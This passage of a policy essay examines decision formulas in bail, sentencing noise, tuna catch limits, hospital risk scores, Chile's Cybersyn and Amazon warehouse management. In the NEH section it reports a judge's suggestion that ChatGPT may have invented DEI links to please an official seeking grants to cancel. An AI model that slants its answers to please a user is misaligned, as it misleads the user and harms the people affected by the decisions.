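Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Using records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, they trained a model to predict from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record whether the defendant would miss a court date. They then used the fact that some judges release many more people than others.

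Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and both see much the same mix of people. Because those 90 were released, the researchers know whether each of them missed court. They remove the 10 with the highest predicted risk, as if the formula had jailed them, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed court and only 9 of the formula's did, the formula made the better choice of whom to jail.

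Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the formula ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. They estimated that following the formula could reduce missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to about 42 per cent without increasing missed court dates. They found similar results in national data.

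The comparison between lenient and strict judges shows only what happens when a formula makes a lenient judge stricter, not how people whom nearly every judge jails would behave if a formula released them. For the policy estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to make assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved, starting from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. A judge who jailed someone because of what happened in the courtroom may have had good reason to expect worse behaviour than the record suggested. The estimates also come from a simulation in which no judge could override the formula. In Kentucky, where judges could reject the scores, the results were much less encouraging.

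A judge may also have aims that the model doesn't measure. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, which makes the comparison between judges and the formula fairer there than in most places. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some other aims and found that the formula could also reduce violent crime and jail fewer Black and Hispanic defendants. But they could not check every aim. For example, a judge may release a single parent despite a high score because the judge thinks the harm to the children matters more.

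*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a later study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compares judges' overrides in bail cases with the algorithm's recommendations, using methods developed to deal with missing outcomes for people in jail. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. This strengthens the case for formulas in bail, but it is also evidence that some judges notice relevant facts that the formula misses. A court that could reliably identify those judges might let them override the score and hold the others to it, though it would need years of data on each judge, and the judges would presumably object.

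### Noise

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were signal, meaning that they react to factors only weakly related to a defendant's risk. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses the word differently, for unwanted variation between people who judge the same case.

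One of their examples is a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 invented cases. In only three of the cases did the judges all agree on whether to send the offender to prison. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years over the same case. Some judges were harsher than others across the board, which contributed a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Judges also disagreed about which cases were worse, perhaps because one was particularly severe on fraud and another on robbery, and this contributed another 2.4 years. Variances add up, so the total standard deviation is

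√(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 years

Real judges hear much more than a written summary, so they might agree either more or less than this. Measuring the disagreement did not require knowing the right sentence for any of the cases. Noise can therefore be evidence against human judgement even where nobody can measure accuracy. The council could test its housing officers for noise by giving two of them the same files, even though it has no record of which households most needed a flat.

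A formula removes this variation. Aegisdottir (2006) points out that the statistical method is potentially 100 per cent reproducible, while an expert's impression is not. The qualification "potentially" is needed because people still have to supply the inputs, and they may do so inconsistently, as the English ambulance trusts did when they sorted their emergency calls.

Consistency also does not protect against a wrong formula. If judges make independent mistakes, some offenders are punished too harshly and others too leniently, and an appeal court may notice that similar cases ended differently. The Dutch grants program made its mistake over travel expenses consistently, so similar cases did not end differently.

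Organisations can reduce noise without a formula by averaging independent opinions. The average of four judges' decisions has half the noise of a single judge's, so the standard deviation of 3.4 years would fall to 1.7. But this takes four times as much of the judges' time, and they must decide before they talk to each other. A hospital might do this for a difficult diagnosis, but a tax agency cannot do it for millions of returns.

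### Agreeing on a cut before anyone needs it

Besides guarding against inaccurate or inconsistent expert judgement, a formula can help people who judge correctly but fail to act. Fisheries officials may accept that a stock is declining and still put off a cut in the catch. The cut costs crews money this season, while the fish it spares take years to grow and may be caught by another country's boats. The officials can promise to cut next year instead, but a year later they have the same reasons to wait.

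Some fisheries therefore use a management procedure, a formula that officials agree on before they know which way it will move the catch limit. Scientists enter monitoring data, and the formula gives the next limit. A very simple invented one would be

next limit = current limit × (1 + 2s)

where s is the yearly trend in the stock. If the stock declines by 5 per cent, s is −0.05, the multiplier is 0.9, and a limit of 10,000 tonnes falls to 9,000. If the decline continues at the same rate, the limit falls to 8,100 and then 7,290. Officials who want to avoid a cut now have to argue for breaking an agreement, which is harder than arguing for a higher number at a meeting where every number is open.

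This rule would work badly in practice. Surveys of fish are inexact, and if the estimated trend is wrong by 5 percentage points, the limit is wrong by 10 per cent of its current value. The rule also ignores the size of the stock. If a stock falls to a twentieth of its original size and stays there, s is zero and the limit never changes. A usable procedure has to smooth the data, restrict sudden changes in the limit and include a target.

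### The southern bluefin tuna procedure

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), an international body whose members include Australia, Japan and Indonesia, has such a procedure. Demand for sashimi, especially in Japan, makes the fish very valuable. According to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025), catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s. By 2010 the spawning stock had fallen to about 5 per cent of its original size.

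The CCSBT's technical specification describes a breakdown in decision-making, with members struggling to agree on a catch limit. The state of the stock was highly uncertain, members disagreed about how to resolve this, scientists had rival ways of assessing the stock, and there was no agreed way to turn their advice into a limit. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier procedure that the commission adopted in 2005. It never came into use, because reviews the next year suggested that past catches had been much larger than the official figures, which cast doubt on the data that went into the formula.

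The commission adopted a new version, the Bali Procedure, in 2011. Scientists could not try out rival formulas on the real stock, so they used computer models of it. *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks* (Hillary, Preece and colleagues, 2015) describes how they chose a wide range of plausible scenarios, from pessimistic to optimistic, and ran each candidate formula in all of them. In each round, the model produces the data that scientists would have collected, the formula sets a catch limit, simulated boats catch the fish, and the stock grows or shrinks. A good formula does reasonably well even in the pessimistic scenarios, so members can adopt it without first agreeing on how many fish there are.

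The Bali Procedure relied partly on an aerial survey of young fish, which the commission decided to end after 2017. Its replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, has set the limits since 2021 and uses three kinds of data. One is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. Another comes from genetic samples of adult and young fish, which scientists search for parents with their offspring and for half-siblings. If they find few related pairs among many samples, there are probably many adults. The last comes from gene tagging, in which researchers take a tiny piece of tissue from two-year-old fish, release them, and look for the same DNA in the following year's catch. The number of two-year-olds is then

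N = T × S / R

where T is the number of fish they tagged, S the number they sampled from the catch and R the number of matches. For 2016, T was 2,952, S was 15,389 and R was 20, which gives about 2.27 million fish.

The procedure combines the three in one formula:

next limit = current limit × (1 + C + K) × G

C depends on the catch rate, K on the trend in adult fish and G on the number of two-year-olds. CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) shows how this worked for 2027–2029. C is zero when the four-year average catch rate is between 0.45 and 1.42, but the average was 1.99, so C was 0.9 × (1.99/1.42 − 1), or about 0.36. K was only 0.008. G was 1 because the average number of two-year-olds, about 1.83 million, was between 1 and 2.6 million. The multiplier was therefore about 1.37, which would have added 7,633 tonnes to the existing limit of 20,647. But the procedure allows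 a change of at most 3,000 tonnes, so the new limit was 23,647.

The scientific committee had some concerns about the catch-rate index, which had by far the largest effect on the result. These concerns mattered less than they might have, because the maximum change would still have applied if the average catch rate had been about 18 per cent lower. The formula also includes caution, because someone had to decide that catching too many fish was a worse mistake than catching too few. If the number of young fish falls 20 per cent below the lower bound, G cuts the limit by 28 per cent, but if it rises 25 per cent above the upper bound, G adds less than 6 per cent.

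The member governments made the most important choices. CCSBT's *Adoption of a new Management Procedure* lists four matters for the commission to settle: how large the stock should become, by when, with what probability, and how far the limit may change at once. Scientists tested targets from 25 to 40 per cent of the original stock. Reaching the highest target by 2035 required big cuts in the catch, while the lowest allowed catches to rise steeply and then fall again. CCSBT's *Report from the Extended Scientific Committee* compares 30 per cent by 2035 with 35 per cent by 2040. The higher target left the stock larger by about 2 per cent of its original size, but reduced the total catch over the whole period by 30,000 to 36,000 tonnes. The committee recommended the lower target, and the commission adopted it with a 50 per cent probability of success. Spencer Roberts, a marine ecologist quoted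 by Mongabay, calls a population 70 per cent below its historic level "a sad conservation goal", a judgement that simulations cannot confirm or refute.

### When members may depart from the formula

The commission adopted separate rules for unusual events. Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, the scientific committee checks every year for exceptional circumstances, such as missing data or a catch rate outside the range that scientists tested. If it finds any, it considers how serious they are and advises the commission, which decides. The metarules are explicitly not for "tinkering" with the limit. Every three years the committee also fully assesses the stock. This assessment is not used to calculate the limit, so it provides a separate check on whether the formula is working. Every six years the committee reviews the procedure itself. The next review, in 2027, will also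 consider whether cheaper data would be good enough.

The committee has found exceptional circumstances several times without recommending a different limit. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish, but the tests had covered numbers that low, so the committee asked for more analysis and left the limit unchanged. In 2025 it still used the formula, despite its worries about changes to the gene-tagging programme. A committee without these rules could easily have spent both meetings negotiating a new limit.

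However, CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) makes the formula's result the limit unless the commission decides otherwise on the basis of information that the procedure does not include. Mongabay reports that since 2021 members have also been free to consider data from the sashimi market and Australian tuna ranches. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit, worries that this invites commercial pressure and wants the formula's result to apply automatically. So far, members have always followed the formula. They can also weaken it by not paying for the data it uses. For one year they did not fully fund gene tagging, and they then restored the money only for 2026.

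The stock has recovered considerably. CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* puts it at about 20 per cent of its original size in 2020. According to the CCSBT's notes on its October 2026 meeting, the latest estimate is 28 per cent, with a range of 21 to 37, and the stock should reach the 30 per cent target by 2028, seven years early. The procedure was only one reason for the recovery. The commission had already reduced the limit to 9,449 tonnes for 2010–11, before it had a working formula, and more young fish than expected joined the stock.

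The formula's ability to resist pressure has also not had its hardest test, because the limit has never fallen from one three-year period to the next. It was 10,449 tonnes in 2012, 17,647 in 2018–20 and 20,647 in 2024–26. Members have accepted smaller increases than they might have liked, but they have not yet had to accept a cut. Restraint in good years is still worth something. For yellowfin tuna in the Indian Ocean, which a different commission manages, scientists recommended a limit of 421,000 tonnes and the members adopted 436,867, according to the *Statement on the conclusion of the 30th session* by the IPNLF, which campaigns for pole-and-line fishing.

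### Where formulas work and where they fail

A formula is attractive for both bail decisions and the management of southern bluefin tuna. Most people agree that defendants should return to court and that the tuna should not disappear. Officials learn within months whether a defendant returned, and every few years how the stock is doing. Both also provide many cases to learn from, since courts decide on bail millions of times a year and scientists could simulate the single tuna stock thousands of times. When people agree on the outcome, feedback is good and there are many similar cases, an organisation should need a strong reason to prefer an expert's judgement.

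The housing office lacks the first two. No later record shows which household needed a flat most, so the council cannot train a formula to predict need or test whether its points score judges need better than the officer does. The score can only reflect what the council thinks need consists of. It may still be worthwhile, because it treats applicants alike and makes it harder for a councillor to get a flat for a friend. But the council cannot cite Meehl to support it, because his argument is about predictions that can be checked against outcomes.

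A formula also cannot settle a dispute about aims. The New York model could be used to reduce missed court dates or to jail far fewer people, and the data cannot show which aim is better. The tuna members agree on the total catch but argue about how to divide it. In 2025 Indonesia, which had less than 6 per cent, asked for 15 per cent on grounds of fairness to developing countries. Japan replied that shares should mainly reflect each member's past contribution to managing the stock. Members left the shares unchanged that year and amended the rules on allocation in 2026, after further negotiation. They could have written a formula for dividing the catch too, but they would first have had to agree on what was fair.

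A poor proxy is harder to notice, because the usual tests of accuracy use the same proxy. A model that predicts arrests may score well against arrest records even if police arrest people in some districts for things they ignore in others. Health programmes that use the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they are have a similar problem. A better algorithm would only predict the proxy more accurately, and an official who knows the district or the patient may be right to disagree with it.

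Rare cases cause trouble for a different reason. When a hospital has recorded only a few deaths, the shrinkage formula can correct for luck, but it cannot supply information that nobody has collected. An unusual case, like the professor's broken leg or the missing traffic sign in the Dutch speeding case, may not resemble anything in the data. The tuna commission lets people depart from the formula for reasons that it does not already take into account, after a named body has examined the evidence. A housing office could similarly let the officer pass over a higher score because of the damp, provided that she records her reason and someone later checks a sample of such decisions. If she gives the same reason every month, damp is no longer an exception, and the council should consider adding it to the form.

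## Who chooses the indicators

If the housing council adds damp to its form, someone has to decide what counts as damp, how many points it is worth and who will check the walls. Different people often make these choices, and the person who makes the most important one may not be senior.

### Six points of control

Suppose a hospital group wants to give extra staff to the wards that look after their patients best. The aim is good care, which nobody can measure directly, so someone picks proxies, perhaps how quickly nurses answer the bell and how patients rate their stay. Someone chooses the data and decides whether to count patients who were too ill to fill in a form. Someone gives each proxy a weight in the total, and someone sets the threshold a ward must reach. Someone also has the power to change any of these choices later.

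In government, the legislature usually sets the aim, at least formally. For example, the United States Congress required flood-control projects to have benefits greater than their costs. In a firm, senior managers set the aim. Legislatures and managers tend to state aims loosely, so whoever has to make an aim countable chooses the proxy. This may be an analyst inside the organisation or a supplier who designed one product for many customers.

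The data often come from records kept for another purpose, such as billing, so the people who run those records and the staff who fill them in have some control over what is measured. Analysts tend to set the weights, because the job looks technical. If a program is trained on past cases, the analyst instead chooses the outcome to predict, and the program calculates the weights that predict it best. Ministers and senior managers more often set the threshold themselves, because it determines how many people qualify and therefore the total cost.

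The legislature or the board formally has the power to change these choices, but in practice that power also depends on who understands the program and what the contract allows. Programmers who translate a statute into code have some of it, and a council that rents its software may find that only the supplier can change a weight. The people the indicators describe rarely have any, although the law sometimes requires employers to consult workers. Some American teachers could not even find out how a formula had produced their scores.

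A choice made at one stage can undo a choice made at another. Councillors may insist that the neediest households come first. But if the supplier measures need by how many times a household has contacted social services, families who never ask for help will come last, and the councillors may not notice.

### Choosing weights

Ward A scores 90 for speed and 60 for care, and ward B scores 65 and 85. If the hospital group gives speed a weight of 0.7 and care a weight of 0.3, the totals are

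A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81

B: 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 85 = 71

and ward A wins by ten points. With the weights reversed, B leads by 79 to 69. The nurses have done nothing differently, and the records are the same. If a ward needs 80 points to get the extra staff, ward A gets them under the first set of weights and neither ward does under the second.

With equal weights, both wards score 75. Equal weights are as much a judgement as any other ratio, because they treat one point of speed as worth exactly one point of care. A ward that beats both A and B on speed and on care comes top whatever the weights, provided that neither is negative. Weights matter when units are good at different things, which is also when people are most likely to argue about the ranking.

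An indicator's announced weight can differ from its actual influence on a ranking. Suppose that speed scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across the group's wards, while patients' ratings of care have a standard deviation of only 3. The board announces a weight of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for care. After weighting, the standard deviation is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points for speed and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for care, so the ranking mostly follows speed even though care has more than twice the weight. An analyst could prevent this by rescaling both sets of scores to the same spread before weighting them, but the board may not know that this step exists. The analyst who decides whether to take it could have more influence on the ranking than the board.

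It also matters when the weights are chosen. A manager who has already seen the scores can pick the ward she prefers and then find weights that put it first. Any weight on speed above one half would put ward A first. The southern bluefin tuna commission made this difficult by adopting its formula before anyone knew whether it would raise or lower the catch limit. A hospital group could similarly publish its weights before the year begins. The weights might still be bad, but nobody could have chosen them to put a particular ward first.

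### Health cost and health need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing, appointments and advice. Places are limited, so they use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients.

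The supplier had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The program did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both racial groups, so a check of its accuracy would have revealed little wrong.

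But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor, and that doctors may have treated them differently or lost their trust. Lower spending on sick patients lowers their predicted cost, so two patients with the same score could differ a good deal in health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated the effect of replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

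The researchers then trained new models on the same data, changing only what the model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The supplier confirmed the original problem in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a combined measure of health and cost. Using this measure reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84 per cent.

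The new proxy is also imperfect, because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Patients who rarely see a doctor will therefore have fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had less access to care, a count of diagnoses would still understate how ill they were, though probably by less than cost did.

Cost was an understandable choice for the supplier. Insurers want to know who will be expensive, and for an insurer that aims to reduce spending, cost is close to what it wants to measure. The problem arose when a hospital that wanted to help the sickest patients used the same score. The supplier had chosen the proxy, and the hospital's managers controlled only the threshold. Lowering it could have admitted more patients but would not have changed the order in which they qualified. To discover the problem, the managers would have had to compare the scores with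 separate evidence about patients' health, as the researchers did.

### A prompt to ChatGPT as the criterion

In the spring of 2025, two American officials in their twenties took control of nearly all these points at once. They were deciding which grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and documentaries. Congress had set the agency's aims in 1965 and given its chairperson the power to make awards, normally after hearing from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Expert panels and NEH staff assess applications before the council gives its advice. Chairs have accepted that advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

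In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed for the scholarly associations that later sued, points out that the orders did not define DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and similar subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

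The two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. They belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body that Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects before that year. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructs what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. (Colleen McMahon is the federal judge in New York who decided the case.)

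Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "melting pot", "citizenship" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated not applicable and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" His standard prompt also told it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

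With this prompt, Fox chose the proxy, the data and the threshold. The proxy for a connection with DEI was ChatGPT's answer to a question containing an undefined term. The data were the descriptions in a spreadsheet, because neither official read the applications or the reviewers' reports. The words "at all" set the threshold about as low as possible. Nobody weighed a project's connection with DEI against its scholarly value.

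ChatGPT linked a museum exhibit around a whale skeleton to DEI because the museum wanted the experience to be inclusive. It also answered yes for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome and for the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, it summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI" without stating any connection. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Nobody tested this, and Fox's wording may explain most of the answers, because he had asked for any connection, however slight, and nearly every humanities project has something to do with culture or a community. A comparison with the staff ratings should have warned him, since on McMahon's account staff had already judged these grants to be unconnected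 with DEI.

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in the lists of grants to cancel, which gave ChatGPT's explanations as the "DEI Rationale". The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written these rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that some of the rationales showed no DEI component and that those grants should continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

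The lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived. The officials had marked 1,057 grants as related to DEI, so they cancelled roughly 420 without that label. Those grants also dated from the previous administration, and Cavanaugh had told McDonald at the start that the money left in such grants could presumably be "clawed back". A grant therefore had little chance of surviving even if ChatGPT answered no. The prompt was the stated criterion for many of the cancellations, but it may have changed the outcome for only a few grants.

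The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. This resembles automation bias, but a simpler explanation is that the officials were looking for grants to cancel and had little reason to question a yes from ChatGPT.

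On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Congress had told the NEH to support work on the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, so the officials had treated part of the agency's legal aim as grounds for cancelling a grant. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants were cancelled and similar ones kept. McMahon took this as evidence that he had not decided. Her reasoning offers a practical test of who controls a decision rule, which is whether the person in charge can explain the criteria. A higher court could disagree about the law, but the government accepted the main facts about the prompt. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of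 Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the NEH has begun to restore the grants.

### Daily figures from Chilean factories

Fifty years earlier, engineers in Chile tried to design a system of indicators that would limit the power of the people at the top. Salvador Allende became president in 1970 and promised to build socialism by democratic means. By the end of 1971, his government controlled more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies, but had little experience running them.

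In *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her 2011 book, the historian Eden Medina describes how the project started. In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at the state development agency CORFO, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer worked on management cybernetics, which applies ideas about feedback and control in machines and living things to organisations. He was especially interested in how a large organisation could stay stable without taking away the autonomy of its parts. Beer arrived in Santiago that November and drew up a plan within days.

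The plan had four parts. A network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines, would connect the factories to a computer in the capital. Software called Cyberstride would check the factories' figures for signs of trouble. An economic simulator would let officials try out policies, and an operations room would show them the results. Chile had only about 50 computers, and the project got time on one of them. The telex machines were easier to find because the national telecommunications company had 400 uninstalled ones in storage.

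Each factory was to send only ten to twelve indices a day. Medina (2015) explains in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* that these typically covered raw materials, energy and the percentage of workers present, which served as a proxy for worker satisfaction. Attendance is easy to count, but it can also depend on whether workers need the wage or whether the buses are on strike. Engineers studied each plant to decide what to measure, and operations research specialists set the range of values that counted as normal.

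Cyberstride had to tell a passing problem from a lasting one. It used Bayesian forecasting, which starts with some idea of how likely each explanation is and revises it as new figures arrive. Suppose a textile mill makes about 100 rolls of cloth a day and one day reports 80. The cause might be a power cut that is already over or a broken machine that will go on holding back production. Say that brief problems are four times as common as lasting ones. The next day the mill reports 80 again. If a figure that low has a 5 per cent chance after a brief problem and a 90 per cent chance during a lasting one, the odds in favour of a lasting problem are now

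(1 × 0.90) / (4 × 0.05) = 4.5

or about 82 per cent. (These numbers are invented, and the real program also looked for gradual trends.) If the specialists have told the program to raise an alarm at 80 per cent, someone gets a message. At 90 per cent, nobody does until another bad day. The choice of starting odds and alarm level therefore affects how often a factory manager has to explain himself.

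### Who received the alarms

Beer's design gave the factory some protection. When the software found an anomaly, the factory would hear first, and higher levels would learn of the problem only if the factory failed to solve it within a set period. The manager of the mill could replace a broken part without a call from the ministry, and officials in Santiago could focus on problems that the factories could not handle. Medina sees the small number of indices as a second protection, because it kept the government from seeing most of what happened on the factory floor.

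The staff did not follow the design. In *Project Cybersyn*, a set of critical notes, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2022) quotes the relevant passage of Medina's book. When the staff who ran the system noticed a problem, they alerted the enterprise, the central telex room at CORFO and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, "all at the same time". Medina comments that removing the safeguard may have been as easy as "having someone from the telex room walk down the hall".

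The safeguard was weak because the figures went to the capital before anyone analysed them. The factory had its period of grace only if people at headquarters kept quiet about what they already knew. They had good reasons not to, because the government was short of goods and under attack from its opponents, and an official who withheld news of a failing factory would have had to explain why. Engineers would have protected the factories better by analysing the figures on site and sending them on only when a problem persisted, but they had only one computer for the whole country.

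Beer also wanted to change who chose the indicators. In a 1972 report to the government, he proposed that workers rather than engineers build the models of the factories, because no one knew a plant better than someone who had spent his life working there. Workers would then run the system they had helped to design. Medina notices a risk Beer did not consider. Once workers have put their knowledge into a program, later managers can use it without needing the workers.

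The government did not carry out the proposal. On Shalizi's reading of the history, trained engineers chose the variables, managers sent in the figures, and ordinary workers had little to do with either. Espejo (2022), who was there, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that the engineers agreed the indicators with both managers and workers, though he is writing about his own project half a century later. Both accounts could be true if engineers drew up a list and then asked people in the factory whether it looked right. That would have let workers object to an indicator, but it would have given them much less control than Beer's plan to let them choose the indicators.

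### What the system achieved

The telex network proved useful in an emergency that had little to do with factory indices. In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike that grew to include about 40,000 drivers and threatened supplies of food and fuel. The government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and to send its remaining trucks where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina believes it helped the government survive.

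Shalizi accepts that the network gave the government time, but he points out that people were sending each other messages without using the software, the operations room or any cybernetic theory. In his view, telegrams would have worked as well. The strike ended with a political compromise in which Allende brought generals into his cabinet.

Cyberstride did run, but slowly. Espejo says that data and reports took a few days to get through, which the team called "almost real time". This was probably too slow for a factory manager, who would already know that his machine had broken by the time a warning arrived from Santiago. Managers therefore had little reason to send their figures promptly, which must have delayed the warnings further. Shalizi judges the software a complete failure as an early warning system. He also found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker had consulted the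 simulator's models. The operations room looked futuristic, but its screens showed slides of charts that graphic designers had drawn by hand.

On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died that day. The new regime had no use for a system to help the state run nationalised industry, so the project ended before anyone could see how it would work over several years.

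### Two readings of Cybersyn

Medina treats Cybersyn partly as a thought experiment. American employers at the time were using computers to speed up work and reduce the skill it required. Allende's government wanted high employment and worker participation, which gave Beer a reason to imagine other uses for computers. Medina thinks governments today could follow the project's example by asking which data they need. She also thinks workers who had built the models would at least have understood how the system evaluated their factory.

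She acknowledges that this is partly speculative. She also mentions critics who called the system technocratic and overcentralised, and Werner Ulrich's later argument that it served the state more than the workers. Some of the contemporary attacks were exaggerated. *New Scientist* warned in 1973 that if Beer succeeded he would have created one of the most powerful weapons in history, but the system collected only a dozen numbers a day from each factory.

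Shalizi admires the people who attempted something so difficult, but thinks the finished system would have been an early "dashboard", a display of performance indicators with alarms. It was not a planning system, because when an alarm went off, managers and officials still had to find another supplier or a spare part themselves. He argues that it did not decentralise anything either. Whether a dashboard gives workers more or less power depends on who can see it, who acts on it, and whom they answer to for the results.

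Shalizi takes most of his facts from Medina's book, so the two disagree mainly about how much credit to give intentions. His reading of who held control seems closer to the evidence. Engineers chose the indicators, specialists set the ranges, and the one rule that protected the factories' autonomy failed while the people who believed in it were still in charge. Medina's reading is more useful for deciding what to build, since a design that never got a fair trial may still be a good one.

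Shalizi also points out that managers might have sent false figures, a problem he says the book does not discuss. They could have hidden a fall in output, or exaggerated a shortage to get more supplies. He thinks this may not have occurred to anyone at the time, but would have mattered if the system had become important. In that case, the simultaneous alarms would probably have made false reporting more likely. A manager who has a week to fix a problem in private can safely report it honestly, but one who knows headquarters will see the alarm when he does has a reason to smooth the figures first, as some English ambulance trusts did.

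The technical obstacle has since disappeared. As Shalizi says, the software would now run on anyone's phone. Every factory manager could therefore have a private alarm, and an organisation that still sends all the figures to headquarters does so by choice. In the 1980s a group in Uruguay used the Chilean forecasting method to track performance indices for the president's office. Espejo was impressed by the software and the president's support for it, but he found nothing in the group's account about using the system to give employees and workers more influence.

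## Automated management at work and the right to contest it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work, such as assigning, monitoring and rating. An Amazon warehouse can record the same worker several hundred times an hour, whereas each of Chile's nationalised factories sent the capital about a dozen figures a day, none of them about an individual worker. At the warehouse, software turns the records into a rate, compares it with a required pace, and may start a series of steps that ends in dismissal. Where workers have a right to contest the result, that right usually covers a particular decision and much less often the measure behind it.

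### From a scan to a dismissal

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 members, each from a different American warehouse. They report that a worker starts a shift by scanning the barcode on her badge. A picker, who collects items for orders, then scans a container, a shelf and an item, over and over. The scans record who handled what, where and when.

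The software converts the scans into a rate of items per hour. Workers said that managers expected more than 200 an hour from new pickers (about one every 18 seconds) and 420 in the busiest seasons (about one every 9 seconds). According to one worker, the rate includes time spent on rest breaks. A picker who has to average 200 an hour over four hours and takes a 15-minute break must therefore work at about 213 an hour for the rest of the time.

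The system then compares the worker's rate with the required rate. At one warehouse, even 99.6 per cent of that rate counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse. The system also records "time off task" after a few minutes without a scan, and a manager may ask the worker to account for it. If the manager does not believe her, she may get a verbal warning, which the manager can escalate. One worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant "instant termination".

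In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise, that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity, without input from supervisors. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes the lawyer's letter, which concerned a dismissed worker in Baltimore and was published by The Verge in 2019. An Amazon spokesperson replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed employees, and the company said that supervisors could override the process. Both accounts could be accurate if the software issues a warning that stands unless a supervisor stops it, in which case a busy supervisor who does nothing leaves the decision to the software.

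### Managers who edit the record

The interviews suggest that managers had considerable discretion and used much of it to correct records. If a conveyor stops or a scanner logs a worker out mid-task, the software counts the lost time against her. Workers talk of "bridging" this time, which means explaining it to a manager, who can then clear it. When the system recorded an hour of one worker's time as a break, her managers believed that she had been working. She attributed this to her decent relationship with them and thought others might have had more trouble.

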